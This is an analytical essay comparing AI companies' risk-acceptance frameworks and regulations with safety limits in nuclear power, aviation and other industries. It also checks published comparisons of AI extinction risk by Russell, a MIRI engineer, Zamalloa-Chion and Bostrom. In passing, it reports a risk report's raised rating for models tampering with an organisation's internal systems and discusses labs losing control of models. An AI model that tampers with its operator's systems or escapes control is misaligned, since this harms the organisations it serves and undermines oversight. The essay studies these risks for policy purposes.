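*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

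None of the twelve companies stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Several did say how severe a harm they had in mind, as these examples from the 2025 frameworks show.

| Company | Harm it describes | Probability it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
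| Meta | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | Not stated |

Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models, explaining that its capability levels for them were exploratory. OpenAI did use numbers for capabilities. For example, one of its thresholds was AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. But no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attackers who get past them, which is the figure the worked example requires.

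Stelling and colleagues graded the documents, not what the companies do, and deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young field. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company is careless, but it does mean that outsiders have little basis for judging whether the company is meeting its own standard. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often applied their capability thresholds without a safety margin and rarely explained how to combine several risks into a decision about the whole model.

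### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company declined to commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

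In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to make "a strong argument" that, for example, users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not attach a probability to "strong" or "significantly". It has since made some of the capability thresholds more precise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, one threshold is a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19. A footnote suggests that there are only hundreds of such experts. The policy now describes the ability and the harm fairly specifically, but it still does not state what probability of that harm is acceptable.

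Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, which is closer to practice in other industries than a list of capabilities would be. Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August give the main findings in words, with the expected harm from known misalignment described as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". The report also raised the risk rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

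A reader cannot compare words such as "low" with an industrial limit. A reasonable person might describe an extinction risk of either 1 in 2 million or 1 in 1,000 per year as low, but under the British scheme the first would be broadly acceptable and the second unacceptable.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, apply criteria for accepting risks, with a safety margin. The margin allows for models becoming more capable after assessment, tests failing to reveal their full abilities, or users getting around the safeguards. For instance, a company with a limit of 1 in 100,000 might hold back any model whose estimated risk was above 1 in a million.

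But the code does not require a numerical limit. A company may express its risk estimate as a probability distribution, as a score such as "moderate", or as a pair of descriptions such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It can therefore comply without stating a probability that anyone could compare with a nuclear limit.

California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold for incidents, such as more than 50 deaths, but no maximum probability. Large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act.

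Legal and company definitions of catastrophe can differ greatly. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its main policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers California's definition in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but probably fall outside Anthropic's main policy.

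Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 may later have to explain an estimate of 1 in 50,000, but it could hardly break a promise to keep the risk "acceptable". A legislature could remove this incentive by setting the limit itself or by having a regulator approve each company's proposed limit.

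### Who sets the limit and who proves compliance

Behrens and Özcan, of the Centre for Future Generations, compared AI with four industries. In all four, public authorities set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it.

| Industry | Who decides what is safe enough | How companies show that they comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National nuclear regulator | Safety analyses or safety cases, licences and repeated inspections |
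| Food | National food agency, following international guidelines | Plans for controlling hazards, and audits |
| Drugs | National drug regulator | Clinical trials, then monitoring of side effects |
| Aviation | Aviation authority | Technical assessments, licences and audits |
| AI, late 2024 | Each company | Mostly voluntary tests and reports |

Behrens and Özcan call the arrangement in AI an inversion, because companies chose their own limits and government institutes could test models only if the companies gave them access. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time was to halt both development and release of a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI's was to halt release but continue development. Two nuclear plant operators in the same country could not choose different rules in this way.

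The EU code and SB 53 have since given public authorities a larger role in checking AI companies, but the companies still largely choose how much risk to accept. The contrast with nuclear power is also less sharp than the table suggests, because the new American rules for reactors let applicants propose their own numerical objectives. Applicants still cannot operate a plant until the regulator has licensed it. AI companies could likewise propose their own limits if a regulator had to approve them before a release. This would take the final decision away from the company, and it would be a smaller change than having a new agency write every limit.

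Even with a public limit, someone still has to check what companies report. Behrens and Özcan point out that Boeing did not share critical information about its MCAS software with regulators or pilots before the two 737 MAX crashes.

### How ten acceptable risks become an unacceptable total

Many AI companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount of risk it adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines: some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and others with competitors' models.

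Suppose the public would accept a total added risk from AI of 1 in 10,000 per year. Ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds 0.9 in 10,000. Each company measures its added risk against the world just before its own release.

| Company | Risk before release, per 10,000 per year | Risk after release, per 10,000 per year | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 | no earlier AI risk |
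| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Fifth | 3.6 | 4.5 | 25% |
| Tenth | 8.1 | 9.0 | 11% |

Each company adds less risk than the limit, but the total is nine times the limit. If the tenth company reports its added risk as a percentage increase, it looks the most careful, although its model adds as much risk as each of the others. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total can rise undetected. To prevent it, a regulator could fix the baseline at a world without these models and divide the allowance among the companies. Each of the ten could then add up to 0.1 in 10,000, and less if an eleventh entered the market.

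Some European transport regulators also require each new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This is reasonable when a new train replaces an old one whose safety the public already accepts. But a new AI model may add to the risk from existing models, and nobody has established that the current level of risk is acceptable.

Adding up the risk from each model does not work when the risks overlap. Suppose all ten models would give a terrorist the same help, and together they add a risk of 9 in 10,000 per year. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another and the risk does not change. Each company could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, although the ten together add nine times the permitted amount.

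The claim that one company's restraint makes no difference is more plausible for misuse than for loss-of-control accidents inside a laboratory. If each company has a separate 0.9 in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of its model, a company that stops removes its whole share of that risk.

### The argument that rivals will proceed anyway

Anthropic defends its change of policy by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace, and the careful one could lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In July 2026 Anthropic still wrote that this situation had not arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

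Suppose the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10% if the most careful company stays in the industry and 11% if it leaves. By staying, the company saves 80 million lives on average, so a rule that forced only this company to stop would do harm. This is the strongest argument for the marginal approach. But a 10% risk is still far above the British limit for members of the public. The company may be making its best available choice while taking part in an activity that no nuclear regulator would license.

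Anthropic's policy partly recognises this distinction. It commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal reasoning plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

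Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their precautions. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

Koessler and colleagues explain how the argument about rivals can be self-defeating. If every company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded both let the company take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. If a third company released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their own, and each could then cite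 the other as a reason to relax them further.

A company that profits from going ahead with a risky AI system is a poor judge of whether its rivals would go ahead without it. The rivals' plans may depend on the company's own, since a release by one company pressures the others to catch up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make. The same reasoning applies to competitors, whose choices others can influence.

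There is now some evidence that a leading company can delay releases for safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If rivals slow down too, it will be harder to argue that restraint by one company achieves nothing. But a pause in general release does not by itself end the risks from internal use. According to SC Media, Anthropic's researchers were already using an unreleased model, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering work in August.

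An airline cannot defend an unsafe aircraft by pointing out that its competitors fly the same type, because the aviation authority can ground them all. A limit that applied to all AI developers would also solve much of Anthropic's problem, and the company thinks third parties should ideally judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. A national regulator could bind every company in its own market but might have little power over development abroad. Unless governments agreed on similar limits, they could then make the same argument about each other that companies make now.

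## Four published comparisons, checked step by step

Persuading governments to agree on a limit requires convincing them that the present risk is too high, and several writers have published comparisons for that purpose. Stuart Russell, the engineer writing for MIRI and Diego Zamalloa-Chion all conclude that AI is far too dangerous, while Nick Bostrom concludes that even a high risk may be worth taking. The same five checks apply to all four comparisons: whether the units match, whether the industry figure is right, whether the industry is a fair standard, how the comparison treats larger harms and benefits, and what evidence supports the probabilities. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years, about 1 in 95 per year, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% by 2100, about 1 in 19,500 per year, can serve as a common test.

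### Russell and the nuclear meltdown

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made his comparison in a newspaper interview in December 2025. He argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (quoted in Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

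Whitworth presents this alongside technology executives' estimates of the probability of catastrophe: 25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Russell's multiples are much lower than these estimates seem to imply. Dividing 10% by 1 in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25% by 1 in a billion gives 250 million, but both results are wrong because a total probability should not be divided by a yearly limit. An AI risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 10% over a century, would give Russell's range. He may have had that in mind, though he did not explain the step. If the 10% applies to a single decade, the multiples are about 1 million and 10 million.

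The meltdown figure is a more serious problem. The American working figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the usual target for a new reactor is 1 in 100,000, and even the strict Dutch limit is 1 in a million. If the world's 400 or so reactors all met Russell's figure, they would average one meltdown every 25,000 years. Reactors have had three accidents with severe core damage since 1979. Russell may have been thinking of a large release of radioactive material, for which Zamalloa-Chion lists 1 in 10 million in Russia and France. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the same argument with a meltdown risk of 1 in a million, but leaves the extinction limit at 1 in 100 million.

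If extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, as Russell assumes, the target for new reactors implies a limit between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year. Hubinger's estimate is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times that limit, and the superforecasters' estimate is 50 to 500 times the limit. Using the American working figure instead makes these multiples ten times smaller, but both estimates still exceed the limit.

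Russell gave no reason for the factor of 10 to 100. A meltdown may kill nobody, so one could argue for a much larger factor. Extending HSE's limit in proportion to deaths gives 1.25 in a trillion per year, which is 800 times stricter than the lower of Russell's two limits. Holding each person's risk constant gives 1 in a million per year, which is 100 times more lenient than the higher one. His limits therefore fall between these two results, even though he derived them from a mistaken figure.

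Russell gave a better reason for them under oath on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. This standard doesn't depend on any nuclear figure. It may be too lenient, because an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once every 100 million years and might leave some people alive. The judge later ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction scenarios in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

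A yearly limit also fits Russell's description of superintelligence. He told Whitworth that the whole world would be boarding a plane that takes off and never lands, so the danger would continue every year after launch. At 1 in 100 million per year, the risk over a thousand years would be 1 in 100,000.

Russell acknowledged that the evidence for the AI estimates is weak. He testified that he could not say where the widely quoted figures come from, and described the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% as a best guess. Any precise multiple is therefore unreliable, but his main demand doesn't depend on one. He wants developers to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined limit. He has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence", as quoted in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's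 Note To World*.

Russell leaves benefits out of his calculation. Koch gives the clear benefit of nuclear power as one reason people accept the risk of a meltdown, and a defender of AI could make the same argument. Russell's conclusion that AI risk is far above a reasonable limit still holds after these corrections for both test estimates, but his "100,000 to a million" holds only under one particular set of assumptions.

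### An oil-industry risk matrix

The engineer writing for MIRI uses a risk matrix, a grid on which companies plot each accident's yearly likelihood against its severity. Each step on the likelihood scale is a factor of ten. In the engineer's made-up examples, a steam valve has a 1 in 10 chance of scalding a worker, and a toxic gas leak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning an operator. Companies colour the grid by urgency. They may tolerate an orange risk while they arrange repairs, but they can shut down the whole plant over a red one.

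The engineer places AI on the grid using the worst credible outcome, extinction, and the median estimate of 5% to 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The engineer thinks extinction is much more likely than that, but only needs to find the right step on the scale. The result is so far outside an ordinary risk matrix that work would already have stopped in the engineer's old job.

The engineer points out that the comparison mixes units. A matrix shows the yearly risk from one source, but the survey figure is a total for the whole field, and the survey question with the 5% median had no deadline. Spread over a century, a 5% to 10% risk is between about 1 in 1,950 and 1 in 950 per year. If ten developers contributed equally, each would account for roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year.

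That is no more likely than the worst risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source, which the engineer puts very roughly at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. After the correction, AI is outside the grid only because of its severity, eight billion deaths instead of one. That is enough to support the engineer's conclusion, because companies that accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death on site do not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby city.

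The refinery figure is rough. The engineer checks it against the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash, which is also about 1 in 10,000. But the refinery figure is the chance that a hazard kills somebody, while the driving figure is the chance that one particular person dies. If 500 workers shared the hazard equally, each would have a 1 in 5 million chance of being killed, and it would take 500 such hazards to match the risk from driving. A footnote in the essay acknowledges that the comparison ignores this difference.

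The engineer also compares the survey estimate with the 3 in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set as the limit for igniting the atmosphere. The estimate is 17,000 to 33,000 times that limit, so the engineer's "about four orders of magnitude" is correct. Comparing totals is reasonable here because the first atomic test was a single event, as the transition to superintelligence would be. The limit is the weak point of the comparison, because Hans Bethe said that Compton had been misunderstood. The survey estimate is also 14 to 27 times NASA's better-documented limit for crewed missions.

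The engineer acknowledges leaving out the lives of future people, which would strengthen the conclusion, and AI's benefits, which could weaken it. The evidence is only a survey of opinions, but a matrix needs less precision than a numerical limit, because an estimate wrong by a factor of three may still fall on the right step. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% is about 1,300 times Compton's supposed limit.

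Engineers normally also state the residual risk after precautions. The essay's guess is that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, the most optimistic of these factors leave a risk of 1 in 20,000, still 17 times Compton's figure. Although the factors are guesses, stating them lets others check the argument. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

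### One list of limits from many fields

Zamalloa-Chion collected risk limits from fields including construction, cars, spaceflight and nuclear power, and wrote each one as log odds, log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a small probability, the log odds are almost the same as its power of ten, so 1 in 10,000 becomes −4. Readers can easily overlook differences in units, as with the aviation and nuclear entries. For American bridges, the list gives both a lifetime target of −3.63 and its yearly equivalent over 75 years, −5.51. Most other entries are in their original units.

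The conversion assumes that a driver spends 300 hours on the road each year, that the same person is the most endangered bystander at 100 rocket launches per year, and that a lifetime is 70 years. It also assumes that every risk is exactly at its limit.

| Entry | Listed value | Original unit | Yearly risk for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure affecting all of a car's brakes | −8 | Per hour | 1 in 330,000 |
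| Death or serious injury of the most endangered bystander at a rocket launch | −6 | Per launch | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cancer from air pollutants, living near the plant | −4 | Lifetime | 1 in 700,000 |

In the original list, the brake limit looks 10,000 times stricter than the air pollutant limit. In yearly units, the air pollutant limit is about twice as strict as the brake limit, and the rocket launch limit is the most lenient. The gap between the strictest and most lenient limits shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to 70.

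Converting everything to yearly units also changes the comparison with AI. Dividing 10% by the listed figures makes AI's risk 1,000 to 10 million times the limits. In yearly units, Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the limit for rocket launches, 3,500 times the limit for brakes and 7,400 times the limit for air pollutants. The superforecasters' estimate is 17 times the limit for brakes and 36 times the limit for air pollutants, but half the limit for rocket launches.

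Converting the units doesn't make the harms the same. Brakes can fail without killing anyone, and cancer is not always fatal. The list also includes the "five sigma" rule in physics, which is a standard of evidence for discoveries, not a safety standard. Another entry records that a 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable for the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, but this doesn't show what chance would have been acceptable. Hubinger's estimate is lower than 1 in 16 per year, but that doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

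The list covers only fields with numerical standards, so it leaves out activities that society tolerates without such standards. Many of its limits, including those for aircraft and buildings, become stricter as more lives are at stake. Under the American guideline for dams, a failure that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. None of the limits was set for human extinction, and none of the entries accounts for the benefits of AI.

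Zamalloa-Chion doesn't estimate AI risk, and thinks abundant caution matters more than a perfectly calibrated figure. Zamalloa-Chion also worries that AI companies will use clever arguments to claim a 1 in 10 billion chance of doom. That worry is justified, because the chance of an error in such an argument would be far larger than 1 in 10 billion.

The list is meant to show that many people are too comfortable with extinction risks far above the limits that protect individual lives. That criticism holds under all three converted limits for anyone who accepts a risk like Hubinger's, but for someone who believes the superforecasters, it depends on which limit one uses.

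### Surgery for a fatal condition

Zamalloa-Chion adds that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Bostrom instead starts from the concern that everyone now alive will die, which superintelligence might prevent or postpone.

Russell and others have compared AI development to Russian roulette, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects this analogy because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will soon die.

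His simplest model assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, giving them an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability of failure *x* therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk is 33%.

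The 1,400-year figure, which is easy to dispute, matters little when the risk is 10%. A 90% chance of 44.4 years is worth the same as 40 years for certain, so a gain of about four and a half years would be enough. Bostrom's result for Hubinger's estimate therefore doesn't depend on near-immortality, though it does assume that people have no safer way to gain those years.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons improve. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk at a steady rate *r*, while people continue to die at the present rate. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

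*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 per year) and *m*₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss is also about 2%. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the formula gives a wait of only eight months. For Hubinger's 10%, the formula gives an immediate launch, or a wait of about 19 months if research halved the risk each year.

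Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. One version discounts the future by 3% a year. Another also assumes that life after success is twice as good and that people are averse to gambling with their lives. The table shows his results when research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait, counting years of life | With 3% discounting | With discounting, better lives and risk aversion | Risk at launch in the last version |
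|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

In the last three rows, Bostrom's planner launches at a risk slightly higher than that of one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. The paper's objection to the roulette analogy is about what happens to people who don't play, not the size of the risk.

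In another version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan in many of these scenarios is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If safety tests are available, the planner deploys sooner when the system passes and waits longer when it fails.

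Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses consistent units throughout, because it treats the launch as a single event and compares total risks with lifetimes. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader found one numerical error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% per year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4. The error doesn't affect the general pattern.

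### Whether humanity resembles the patient

Surgery is harder to defend as the comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent and a failed operation kills only the patient. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom's analysis gives the patient's preferences no role and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. People may want their children to grow up, or the world to continue, more than they want a longer life.

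Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. No survey has settled this, and Bostrom's model can't, because it calculates what would lengthen people's lives rather than what they would choose.

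Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of valuing outcomes, though it might be one part of a more complex view. The paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without that qualification, so readers can easily take the paper as advice to proceed.

The models count only people alive now. The reader who found the numerical error also recalculated the case with a 20% risk, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The best wait increased from eight months to 11 years. People now alive would still expect about 1,000 years of life, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for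 humanity, and that selfish people should accept higher risks.

The reader who did the recalculation also questioned how the model treats extinction. Bostrom allows the probability of doom to mean the expected fraction of people who die, so a 97% chance of killing everyone counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Few people would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same.

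The benefits are also uncertain. Like Jones's model, the calculation assumes that everyone shares in them. Ordinary medicine might provide some of the gain without the risk, so Bostrom also considers a case where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 per year before launch. If the technology is available now and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause then increases from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He does not estimate how likely such medical progress is, so readers can't tell how much weight to give these longer pauses.

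Bostrom's figures for the speed of safety research and the medical benefits are not based on measurements. He varies the initial risk from 1% to 99% and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. This makes the general pattern more credible than any single result, but the pattern still depends on counting only the lifetimes of existing people. Within that scope, his conclusion holds. Accepting a risk far above any industrial limit could still lengthen the lives of people now alive, but this doesn't show that anyone may impose that risk on them.

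### Results of the checks

The multiples in the table use yearly risks for Russell and Zamalloa-Chion, and total risks for the one-off limits in the MIRI essay's column.

| Check | Russell | MIRI engineer | Zamalloa-Chion | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Unclear conversion from totals to yearly risks | Total for a whole field on a yearly scale for single hazards | Hourly, yearly, per-launch and lifetime figures in one list | Consistent |
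| Industry figure | Meltdown limit 10 to 1,000 times stricter than regulators' figures | Refinery figure rough, Compton's disputed | Limits for different kinds of harm | No industrial limit |
| Choice of industry | Nuclear power, a fairly good match | Oil workers, who have more choice than the public | Only fields with numerical standards | Surgery, which requires consent |
| Scaling and benefits | Unexplained factor of 10 to 100, no benefits | Severity included, no benefits | Many limits stricter for more deaths but none set for extinction, no benefits | Large assumed benefits, no future people |
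| Evidence on AI | Executives' and experts' opinions | Survey of researchers | No estimate of its own | Assumed values over a wide range |
| Hubinger's estimate as a multiple of the limit | 10,000 to 100,000 | 33,000 (Compton), 27 (NASA) | 100 to 7,400 | Justified by 4.4 extra years of life |
| Superforecasters' estimate as a multiple of the limit | 50 to 500 | 1,300 (Compton), 1 (NASA) | 0.5 to 36 | Justified by about two extra months of life |
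| Does the conclusion survive? | Yes, but not the stated multiple | Yes, mainly because of the severity | Yes for Hubinger's estimate, depends on the limit for the superforecasters' | Only for the life expectancy of people now alive |
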